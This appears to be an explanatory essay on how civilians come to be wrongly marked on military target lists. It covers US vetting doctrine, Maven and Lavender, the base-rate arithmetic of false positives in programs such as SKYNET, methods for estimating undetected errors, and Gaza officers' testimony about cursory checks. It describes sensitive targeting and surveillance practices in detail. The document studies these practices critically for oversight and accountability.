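# Oversight for Detecting Civilians Wrongly Marked by Automated Targeting Systems

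## How target lists are made and where a civilian can be wrongly marked

Armed forces that strike from a distance work from target lists, which record the people, places or objects they have approved, or may approve, for attack. Analysts compile these lists from satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and old files, and software now helps find, sort and rank the entries. Some entries are wrong marks, meaning that they list a civilian or a civilian object, such as a home or a school. The people affected seldom know they are on a list and cannot object, so the error is usually found only if someone inside the force looks for it or outsiders investigate after a strike.

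The United States publishes much of its targeting procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for attack or other action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* more broadly includes any person, group, object or area on which a force can create a physical or psychological effect, but the United States has formally reserved the right to keep its own definition. Under the US definition, a civilian who does nothing for the enemy cannot be a target, so most wrong marks rest on a false belief about what someone does or what a building is for.

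### From detection to a place on the list

Suppose a drone films a walled building on the edge of a town, and an analyst believes that an armed group runs its radio traffic from inside. Any US regional command, military service or defence agency can nominate the building. Staff open an electronic folder on it and enter it in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the military's central catalogue of sites, with a numerical code for its function. A separate reviewer checks whether the folder is complete and returns it to the nominator with comments if it isn't. Once the folder passes, the building becomes a candidate target.

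The next step is vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind the target is accurate. Four agencies normally take part: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles maps and imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), they review nine elements of the folder, including the building's location, its function and the sources behind the claim. Each agency agrees, agrees with comments, disagrees or abstains. The usual deadline is ten working days, or 48 hours for an urgent request, and a session should cover about twenty candidates.

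An agency abstains when it has no expertise or intelligence of its own on the target. The vetting rules set no minimum number of votes in favour. If one agency agrees and three abstain, the building has had only one outside check. The votes are also not binding, so a commander may attack a target that an agency has disputed.

The commander may also skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against this and wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated". *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights another warning, printed in bold in the same manual, that carelessness in developing targets can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Two years later the Joint Chiefs called vetting optional. They reserved it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or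 that may serve both civilian and military purposes. They argued that vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave too little time for the riskiest cases.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. At twenty targets per vetting session, that many would take at least 650 sessions, although staff could have vetted many of them years earlier. To single out doubtful targets for review, the commander has to know in advance which ones are doubtful, and a building that everyone wrongly believes to be a barracks would not be among them.

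Validation is a separate check that doctrine requires. It establishes that an attack would be lawful and would fit the commander's orders. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a general or admiral, typically the head of operations, decides. The candidate formally becomes a target only once that officer approves it. Validation is poorly suited to catching errors of fact because the lawyer mostly works from the folder. If the folder wrongly describes a site as a command post, the lawyer will assess the attack as one on a command post.

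Staff must also check the building against the no-strike list, which names places protected from attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) puts hospitals, schools, places of worship and refugee camps in the more sensitive category, and homes, markets and most public utilities in the less sensitive one. Commands have to compare their target lists with the no-strike list whenever any of them changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before attacking.

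This comparison catches a building that appears on both lists. It will probably miss a school that the database records only as a military post, because staff begin the no-strike list by searching the same database for protected function codes, and that search will not return a school with a military code. Aid organisations, allies and other government departments can report places the search has missed, and a command may add a place to the list before anyone has verified it.

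A protected building can also lose its protection. If an armed group moves into a school, the regional commander or a delegate can approve it as a target, and staff add a second, "hostile" code beside the original one. They can skip this paperwork when troops are taking fire from the building, or when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait. If the building shows no sign of returning to its old use after twelve months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise removing the protected record and leaving only the military one, though analysts should keep reviewing the removed entry.

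The intelligence behind a listed target also goes out of date. Each command sets a limit on its age, and a target whose intelligence is older than that should go through vetting and validation again. Within the limit, staff should repeat the vetting only if they have observed a significant change in what the target does, so a change that nobody observes does not trigger new vetting.

### From the list to the strike

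Before an attack, trained analysts estimate the harm to nearby civilians, a procedure the military calls collateral damage estimation. They work out how far the weapon's effects reach, identify the protected people and objects within that distance, and check whether a different weapon, fuse or aimpoint would spare them. If not, they estimate casualties. Under the 2015 rules, the imagery behind the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence gives no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to mistake the resulting figures for "ground truth".

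The 2015 rules also provided for a cut-off value, a predicted number of civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. The Pentagon later dropped the cut-off from its doctrine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

With or without a cut-off, the estimate does little to protect someone who is wrongly marked, because analysts count the people around the target and take the target as given. The first of the estimate's five basic questions is whether anyone has positively identified the target, but making that identification is not mainly the analyst's job. If the force has marked a civilian as a fighter, the analyst treats that person as the target and does not count them among the predicted casualties. Buildings are a partial exception, because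 staff must count the civilians inside any building they have classed as serving both military and civilian purposes.

The joint force commander then approves, changes or rejects a prioritised list for the coming period. Strikes that would exceed the theatre's limits on civilian harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision. The unit that receives the order plans the mission and must confirm the target's identity by sight, electronic signals or other technical means.

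After a strike, analysts assess the physical damage, the effect on the target's function and the effect on the enemy's wider system, and they advise whether to strike again. None of this tests whether the target was marked correctly. If a building marked as a military target was actually a school, analysts still record its destruction as a success, because the building can no longer serve the function described in its file. A review of harm to civilians could expose the mistake, but in 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that this was "not yet included in current assessment literature". By 2018 they had listed it among the things the assessment phase should produce.

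Vetting is the only one of these checks that the doctrine labels optional, but commanders may depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances. Commands may also adapt their validation and listing procedures to the pace of operations, as long as an authorised officer still approves each target.

### Planned targets, targets of opportunity and autonomous weapons

The full sequence applies to deliberate targeting, in which staff choose targets in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These may be known targets that were not on the day's plan or unexpected ones, such as a missile launcher on a road. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Validation and the no-strike check still apply, but they happen quickly and with less detail on file. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can go through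 almost the whole sequence alone, with a much shortened approval process.

Planned targets and targets of opportunity tend to be wrongly marked for different reasons. A planned target may have years of records behind it, and the danger is that they are out of date. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that people review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which gives them a late chance to notice outdated records. The information on a target of opportunity is fresh, but people may have only minutes to question it.

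Software can assist on either route without choosing whom to attack. A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who decides, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. By this definition, the main US system, Maven, is decision support. So is Lavender, an Israeli system reported to score people in Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. The definition requires a person to make the final choice, but it doesn't specify how much that person must know about the target or how long they must spend on it.

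### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. The software company Palantir has since built it into a system that combines radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven replaces "eight or nine systems". According to Klare, commanders can ask Maven for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It proposes which unit should attack, by what route and with which munitions. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

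Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do part of this work. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024. The government has since barred the company from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and others. Accounts differ on what the models contribute. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Albergotti reports that the language model scans and summarises documents, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from a list that people have built up over decades. Both could be true if many of the "suggested" targets were old entries that the software retrieved and ranked. Maven would then have passed on earlier mistakes faster without making new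 ones.

Maven does not fire weapons and has no authority to validate a target. Combining data also does not verify it. The Decoder reports that at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so a correction made on one side may never reach the other. Software could help catch errors. A reviewer who notices something odd can already request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, and some targeting experts want automatic checks against public maps. But the image comparison depends on a person becoming suspicious first, and Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House has warned that people may come to rely on the system too much to question it.

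### Four kinds of wrong mark

In the simplest case, an analyst or a program mistakes a man for a fighter because the two share a name or because his calls and movements resemble a fighter's. Vetting has a fair chance of catching this mistake, because another agency may know who he is.

A civilian can also be wrongly marked because he carries a phone that used to belong to a fighter, for example one his brother gave him. No agency that checks the file will find an error, because the number did belong to the fighter. To catch the mistake, someone would have to establish who is carrying the phone at the time of the attack. The US definition of positive identification includes electronic means, so it seems to allow a crew to confirm the phone without ever seeing the man, unless the rules for the operation require more.

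A target file can also have the right coordinates but an outdated description, because the building's use has changed. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026 had once been part of a military base, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that it had been walled off and repurposed by 2016. Recent imagery can reveal such an error if someone compares it with older images or examines it without assuming that the file is correct.

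Finally, the definition of "militant" may be so broad that it includes civilians. For example, a force might count everyone on the payroll of an armed group's political wing as a militant, including clerks and drivers. Even if it identifies a clerk correctly, the clerk is still a civilian. US documents contain categories that could be stretched this way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated people who voluntarily act as human shields as direct participants in hostilities, and left them out of casualty estimates. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs listed the "active or passive support of the population" among the possible components of an insurgency. That passage is about analysing an enemy and does not permit attacks on supporters, but it shows how broad a category can be. Better intelligence does not help with this kind of error, because the facts in the file are true. Somebody has to challenge the definition,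 because a force that checks for mistakes using its own definition will record the clerk as correctly identified.

### Three moments at which someone can catch the error

A civilian can first be wrongly marked when a target is listed, between nomination and validation. This stage allows the most time for review, and several agencies can compare what they know. But they all read the same folder, which describes the target as it was on a particular date.

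The second check comes just before the attack, when staff review the target again and the crew confirms its identity. This is the best opportunity to notice that a phone has changed hands or that a barracks has become a school. But staff also have the least time then, and calling off the attack means halting an operation already under way.

The third chance to catch the error comes after the attack. It is then too late to protect the people in the building, but reviewers who correctly identify the error can still remove other wrong entries from the list and establish who approved this one. To do so, someone has to ask who was inside as well as whether the weapon hit its target.

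## What the arithmetic of error shows

A force that wants to find the civilians on its target list needs a rough estimate of how many there are. A single figure such as "99 percent accurate" is rarely enough to produce one, because several error rates go by similar names and the number of wrong marks depends on how many fighters there are as well as on how good the software is.

### Error rates when fighters are rare

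Take some invented round numbers. Software examines a million civilians and 10,000 fighters, and marks 1 percent of the civilians and 80 percent of the fighters:

| | Marked as a target | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Civilians | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 992,000 | 1,010,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of examined civilians whom the software marks as targets. Here it is 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or 1 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of marked entries that are wrong, which is 10,000 out of 18,000, or 56 percent. Both rates count the same 10,000 civilians but divide by different totals. Although the software marks 1 percent of civilians, an officer who picks a name from the list at random is more likely than not to pick a civilian.

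Accuracy, in its technical sense, is the share of all the people examined that the software classifies correctly. In this example it is 998,000 out of 1,010,000, or 98.8 percent. A program that marked nobody would do slightly better, at 99.0 percent, because it would be right about every civilian. Google advises machine-learning developers to avoid using accuracy when one group is much rarer than the other.

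Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate. When it changes, the false discovery rate changes too, even if the software performs exactly as before:

| Fighters among a million civilians | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 93% |

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters marked and *f* the false positive rate, the false discovery rate is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]. When fighters are rare, *f* has to be much smaller than *b* for the list to be mostly right. With 10,000 fighters, the software could mark only about 890 of the million civilians to keep the false discovery rate at 10 percent, a false positive rate below 0.09 percent.

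Wainer and Savage give a more extreme example, an imaginary phone-tapping program that is right 99 percent of the time about both terrorists and non-terrorists. In a country of 300 million people with 3,000 terrorists, it would report 2,970 of the terrorists and 2,999,970 innocent people, so only about one report in a thousand would be correct. It is easy to overlook this when someone quotes error rates without the base rate, and the University of Pennsylvania's *The accuracy of yes/no classification* warns that even very sophisticated people make this mistake.

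### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem when it searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, who carry messages by hand. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's June 2012 slides describing the search. Its analysts had records for about 55 million phones and wanted to find those whose owners travelled and made calls like known couriers. They used 80 measures of behaviour, including how many cell towers a phone had connected to.

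The analysts had only seven known courier phones to learn from. In each test they held one back, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one from a large set of random Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. A simple method, which compared each phone with the average courier, wrongly flagged 20 percent of the random phones when set to miss half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, reduced this to 0.18 percent. The analysts then added training examples by taking numbers with "interesting" travel patterns from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

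Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18 percent of 55 million people is about 99,000. Even the lower rate of 0.008 percent is 4,400 people. The slides don't give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so nobody can calculate the false discovery rate from them. If there were 200, the improved software would have found 100 of them and wrongly flagged 4,400 other people, so 98 percent of its list would have been wrong. For half the list to be right, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers.

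The rates are also unreliable. In a test set of 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones. The share of couriers found is based on only seven examples, so if the software found four of them, the true share could be from about 18 to 90 percent. The statistician Patrick Ball told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

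The analysts did have some evidence that the scores were better than chance. When they ran the software on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 with the highest scores were already under surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But being under surveillance doesn't prove that someone is a courier, and the agency may have picked some of those phones because of the same travel patterns the software measured. The slides include no comparable check on the other 479.

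The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide named his employer but also recorded him as a member of al-Qaeda. The Intercept (2015) reported that his movements and calls resembled those of known couriers. Another NSA presentation listed signs to look for, including airport visits, overnight trips and phones that only receive calls. A journalist covering al-Qaeda could plausibly show several of these signs.

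Grothoff and Porup suggested in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that the software's mistakes might have led to drone strikes, but the slides don't show that. A second set of slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists the courier models as one input among several and includes a stage where analysts sort the results. An intelligence agency may also prefer to follow a courier than to kill him. Flagging a journalist who meets al-Qaeda members might count as a success for surveillance but would be an error on a list of people to attack, so an error rate measured for surveillance can't be applied directly to targeting.

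### What "90 percent accurate" could mean for 37,000 people

The best-known error figure for a system reported to mark people for attack is Lavender's. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Israeli officers checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, found it 90 percent accurate, and then used it for a list that reached 37,000 people. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) notes that the factual basis of the account is disputed. The figures still help show how much the meaning of "accurate" matters.

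If 90 percent is the share of marked people whom the system marked correctly, the false discovery rate is 10 percent and the list contains 3,700 wrongly marked people. This reading fits +972 Magazine's description best, because the officers reportedly drew their sample from people already marked.

The 90 percent figure could instead be the share of fighters the system found. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. Finding 90 percent of them would account for 22,500 to 27,000 of the 37,000 marks. The remaining 10,000 to 14,500 would be wrong, or 27 to 39 percent of the list.

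The 90 percent figure can hardly be accuracy in the technical sense. If the system had scored all of Gaza's 2.3 million people and classified 90 percent of them correctly, it would have been wrong about 230,000. At most about 30,000 of those could be fighters it missed, so it would have marked about 200,000 civilians, far more people than were on the whole list.

Even the figure of 3,700 is hard to reconcile with the pre-war estimates, because it would mean that 33,300 marks were correct, more than the estimated size of Hamas's military wing. Lavender reportedly also marked members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the estimates may have been too low. But +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. If the checkers counted a police officer or a rescue worker as correctly marked, the list held more civilians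 than the sample suggested.

The estimated error rate also depends on which people happen to be sampled. If the officers checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a standard error of the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, which gives a range of 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many checks.

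This margin covers only the chance in choosing whom to check. It assumes that the sample was random and that the checkers recognised every error in it. If they recognised only half, a finding of 10 percent would point to a true rate of 20 percent, or 7,400 people. Checkers who rely on the same phone records as the software are likely to miss some of its mistakes, such as marking a civilian who carries a fighter's old phone.

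A sample of this kind also tests only one step. Wolf distinguishes three: deciding which groups a force may lawfully attack, sorting individuals into those groups, and then identifying and locating each person. Mistakes at these steps compound. If 10 percent of the people on a list are civilians, and the force goes to the wrong place for 10 percent of the fighters, only 81 percent of its attacks will be aimed at a fighter in the right place.

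### When the estimate stops applying

An error rate measured on one list doesn't apply to a longer list made with the same software. Lavender reportedly gave people scores from 1 to 100. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says that officers set the score above which a person could become a target. Lowering that threshold adds people who resemble known fighters less closely.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people score above 90, and 10 percent of them are civilians. The force runs short of targets and lowers the threshold to 80, which adds another 10,000 people, 40 percent of them civilians. Now 5,000 of the 20,000 people on the list are civilians, so the false discovery rate has risen from 10 to 25 percent. An officer reviewing the new names is working with a group that is 40 percent civilian, but the only error rate on file is still 10 percent.

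One officer told +972 Magazine that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets. If so, the 90 percent figure would apply to those days only if staff had drawn a new sample. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold could amount to "an effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population".

The estimate can also go out of date even if the threshold doesn't change. The commander of the unit that built Lavender suggested in a book that a person's score be raised for changing phones every few months or moving house often. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used those signs. If it did, the war would have pushed up civilians' scores, because hundreds of thousands of people were fleeing their homes and many were losing or sharing phones. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*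 (2026) raises the related problem that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system used in another.

Success in finding fighters has a similar effect. If half of the 10,000 fighters in the first example die or leave, software with the same error rates will mark 4,000 fighters and 10,000 civilians. The false discovery rate rises from 56 to 71 percent, although the civilians' behaviour has not changed.

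### Estimating the errors nobody has found

All of these figures depend on someone recognising wrong marks. Two standard statistical methods help estimate how many errors the checkers have missed.

A method that ecologists use to count animals they can't all catch can also estimate how many wrong marks on a target list reviewers have missed. Two reviewers check the same entries without consulting each other. Suppose the first finds 30 wrong marks and the second finds 20, with 12 found by both. The first reviewer has caught 12 of the second's 20, or 60 percent. If the first reviewer also caught 60 percent of all the errors, the 30 they found imply a total of 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap: 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the reviewers found 38 different errors, so an estimated 12 remain undetected.

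With counts this small the estimate is rough. Chance alone would allow a true total anywhere from the 38 already found to about 60.

The method also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are about equally easy to find. Both assumptions may well fail for target reviewers. If both reviewers read the same folder, they will tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the list has 100 wrong marks, and half of them can't be detected from the folder. The reviewers could find the same numbers as above and estimate 50 errors, when there are another 50 that neither could have found. The estimate improves if the second reviewer has different evidence, such as recent photographs or information from people who live nearby. But if each reviewer specialises in a different kind of error, the overlap shrinks and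 the estimate is too high.

The other method applies when checkers find no errors. If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the highest error rate reasonably consistent with a clean result. After 300 clean checks, the true rate could still be near 1 percent, or 370 people on a list of 37,000. To support a claim that fewer than one entry in a thousand is wrong, a force would need about 3,000 checks with no errors.

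This rule requires random selection and checkers who recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of error, no number of clean checks will rule it out.

### The self-confirming record

A force can learn its error rate from the results of its strikes only if someone finds out who the dead were. If staff log each dead target as a fighter because the target list described them that way, the log will match the list however many mistakes the list contains.

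In a hypothetical list of 1,000 people, 100 are civilians. A force kills 400 people chosen at random from the list, including 40 civilians, and logs all 400 as fighters. An analyst who later compares the list with the log finds no errors in 400 cases. By the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate should be below 1 percent, but it is 10 percent. If the force then uses the log to retrain its software, the phone records of the 40 civilians become examples of how fighters behave, and the software will be more likely to mark people like them. The literature review *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* describes such self-reinforcing effects as a general weakness of software that tries to predict terrorism.

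The emptywheel blog post *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* applies this point to SKYNET. Zaidan was alive and well known, so outsiders could see that the NSA had labelled a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda. If a drone had killed a less prominent man with the same travel pattern, and nobody had identified him, the agency would never have learned who he was. Grothoff and Porup cite an estimate by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, most of whom the US government classified as "extremists". That classification doesn't show how many of the dead had been identified.

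A log that keeps "unidentified" as a separate category at least shows how many of the dead have not been identified. If investigators identify 300 of the 400 dead, find 15 civilians among them and record the other 100 as unidentified, the number of civilians killed is between 15 and 115. If staff record the 100 as fighters instead, the log will show exactly 15 civilian deaths.

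## Testimony from Gaza about checks on machine-marked people

The most detailed public account of how soldiers check people marked by software comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, and had used AI to produce targets. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. They mostly described the first weeks of the war and how the army treated men it took for junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

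### How Lavender produced its list

In earlier wars, the officers said, the only people the army bombed in their homes were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone number, and learn when he was at home. Staff could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it didn't know who they were.

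The Israeli army used Lavender to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Staff gave the software data on known members, and it scored almost everyone else in Gaza by how closely their surveillance records resembled those of the known members.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the likely method from a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The speaker described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which software trains on some people whom analysts have labelled as militants and a much larger number of unlabelled people, who include both civilians and undiscovered militants. Developers can test whether the software recovers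 known militants, as the NSA did with its seven couriers, but they can't work out how many of the new people it marks are civilians unless someone investigates a sample of them.

According to the officers, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when an army investigation found the software to be 90 percent accurate. Because of that finding, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

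### The 20-second check

The sources said that the only remaining identity check for junior targets was an officer confirming that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because neither group has women in its military wing. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's, which suggests that he was listening to calls. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was male, B. could approve the bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian casualties.

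This check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, because the officer would hear a woman and reject the target, but an officer who heard the militant's brother would approve the strike. The sources said the army had no way to detect a civilian man marked in error and knew that the remaining supervision would not find such mistakes. B. said strikes often killed the son, brother or stranger who was carrying a militant's phone, along with his family.

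One officer defended the procedure by saying that there is no time in war to verify every target, and that a junior militant doesn't justify the effort. Checking all 37,000 people on Lavender's longest list for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or a little over two weeks for a hundred analysts working twelve-hour days. The officers didn't say how many analysts the army could have spared. B. defended the procedure by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That may be a good reason to let software propose names, but it doesn't justify failing to check who is carrying the phone.

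### Why the software marked civilians

B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to phones that had passed to someone else. Another officer said that Gazans changed phones all the time during the war, because they lost them or gave them to a friend or a wife, and that no automatic method could reliably match numbers to people. Lavender also marked men who shared a name and nickname with a militant. It marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled a militant's.

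A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender blamed the training data for some of this. The team had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers. Software trained on these people's records will tend to mark their colleagues. The source said it will also mark people with no connection to the ministry whose calls resemble those of its staff.

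The army's definition of a Hamas operative also changed. B. said that when it was broader, the software began to mark police and civil defence workers, who help the Hamas government but hardly endanger soldiers. Another officer asked whether the term should cover people who help Hamas without a salary, or former members. A source said that Lavender also marked some minors. Human Rights Watch adds that Israeli military law defines hostile organisations broadly, and that in the West Bank the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations. It warns that using similar definitions in Lavender would put more civilians at risk, though it doesn't claim that the developers did so.

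### From a marked man to a bombed house

Officers copied names from Lavender's list into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people in a day on his own initiative because attacks had decreased. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, though it couldn't confirm other technical details. It warned that neither cell-tower data nor GPS is accurate enough by itself to show that a particular person is in a particular building.

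Even when Lavender had marked the right man, the army could bomb the wrong house. In one case, the army believed its target was at home at 8 p.m. and attacked at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a home while the target was absent, which happened because nobody had checked again whether he was there.

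The officers said the army also stopped counting the people inside a house and relied on software to estimate the number. The software took the number of pre-war residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people, even if displaced relatives had moved in. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that fit this description in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included civilian movements, the number of attacks and population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch couldn't definitively confirm how the military used the data.

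In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after an assassination to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said the army dropped this procedure for junior targets to save time. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the staff moved on to the next name. The staff therefore had no routine way to find out that a dead man had been a civilian, or to look for others Lavender had marked for the same reason.

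A separate program, the Gospel, lists buildings. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says the Gospel proposes targets that include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel finds targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The six officers gave no error rate for the Gospel, and their account of the 20-second check applies only to people marked by Lavender.

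### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

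In its reply, the IDF also said that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It said that commanders make this assessment from what they know before the strike, and that nobody should judge it by the results. It called unguided bombs standard weaponry in developed militaries and said that a clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and military assets in homes, hospitals, mosques and schools. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that it investigates exceptional incidents. In a separate statement to +972 Magazine, it denied that a kill list existed and called its software "auxiliary tools".

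Much of this reply is about what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts skipped the required examination, or if commanders counted the 20-second check as that examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The IDF's claim that no software predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 presentation. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained the slides and a recording, the speaker said the tool had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders. He also said that people make the final decisions, so the IDF may mean only that software suggests names. But a tool that scores people by their resemblance to known militants makes a prediction, even if an analyst decides what to do with the score.

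### How much weight the testimony can bear

The officers agree more closely about the procedure than about the numbers. Four of them said that 37,000 people were marked. Two described a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each junior target, up to 15 according to one and up to 20 according to the other. Only B. said that each target got 20 seconds and that phones caused most of the mistakes.

Some of the officers described their own unflattering conduct, which they are less likely to have invented. They were also not all critics, since B. and at least one other officer defended the reliance on Lavender. However, people who agree to speak to a journalist may have seen worse things than their colleagues. One officer came forward because a strike on the wrong house had troubled him, and B. did so partly because he had come to think the bombing policy endangered Israelis.

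The sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said that the army mass-bombed junior militants only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army gave sweeping approval to Lavender about two weeks into the war, and entered everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking programs some weeks later. If E. is right, the army may have bombed relatively few homes under the loosest rules. By April 2024, the sources said, the army was no longer generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure. The testimony therefore covers an early phase of one war and may not describe how the army checks targets now.

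+972 Magazine published no order setting out the check that a target was male, no log of approvals and no results from the sample. RUSI argues that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. This matters most for the error rate, because the 90 percent figure comes from the army's own test, as described by officers, and no outside body has repeated it.

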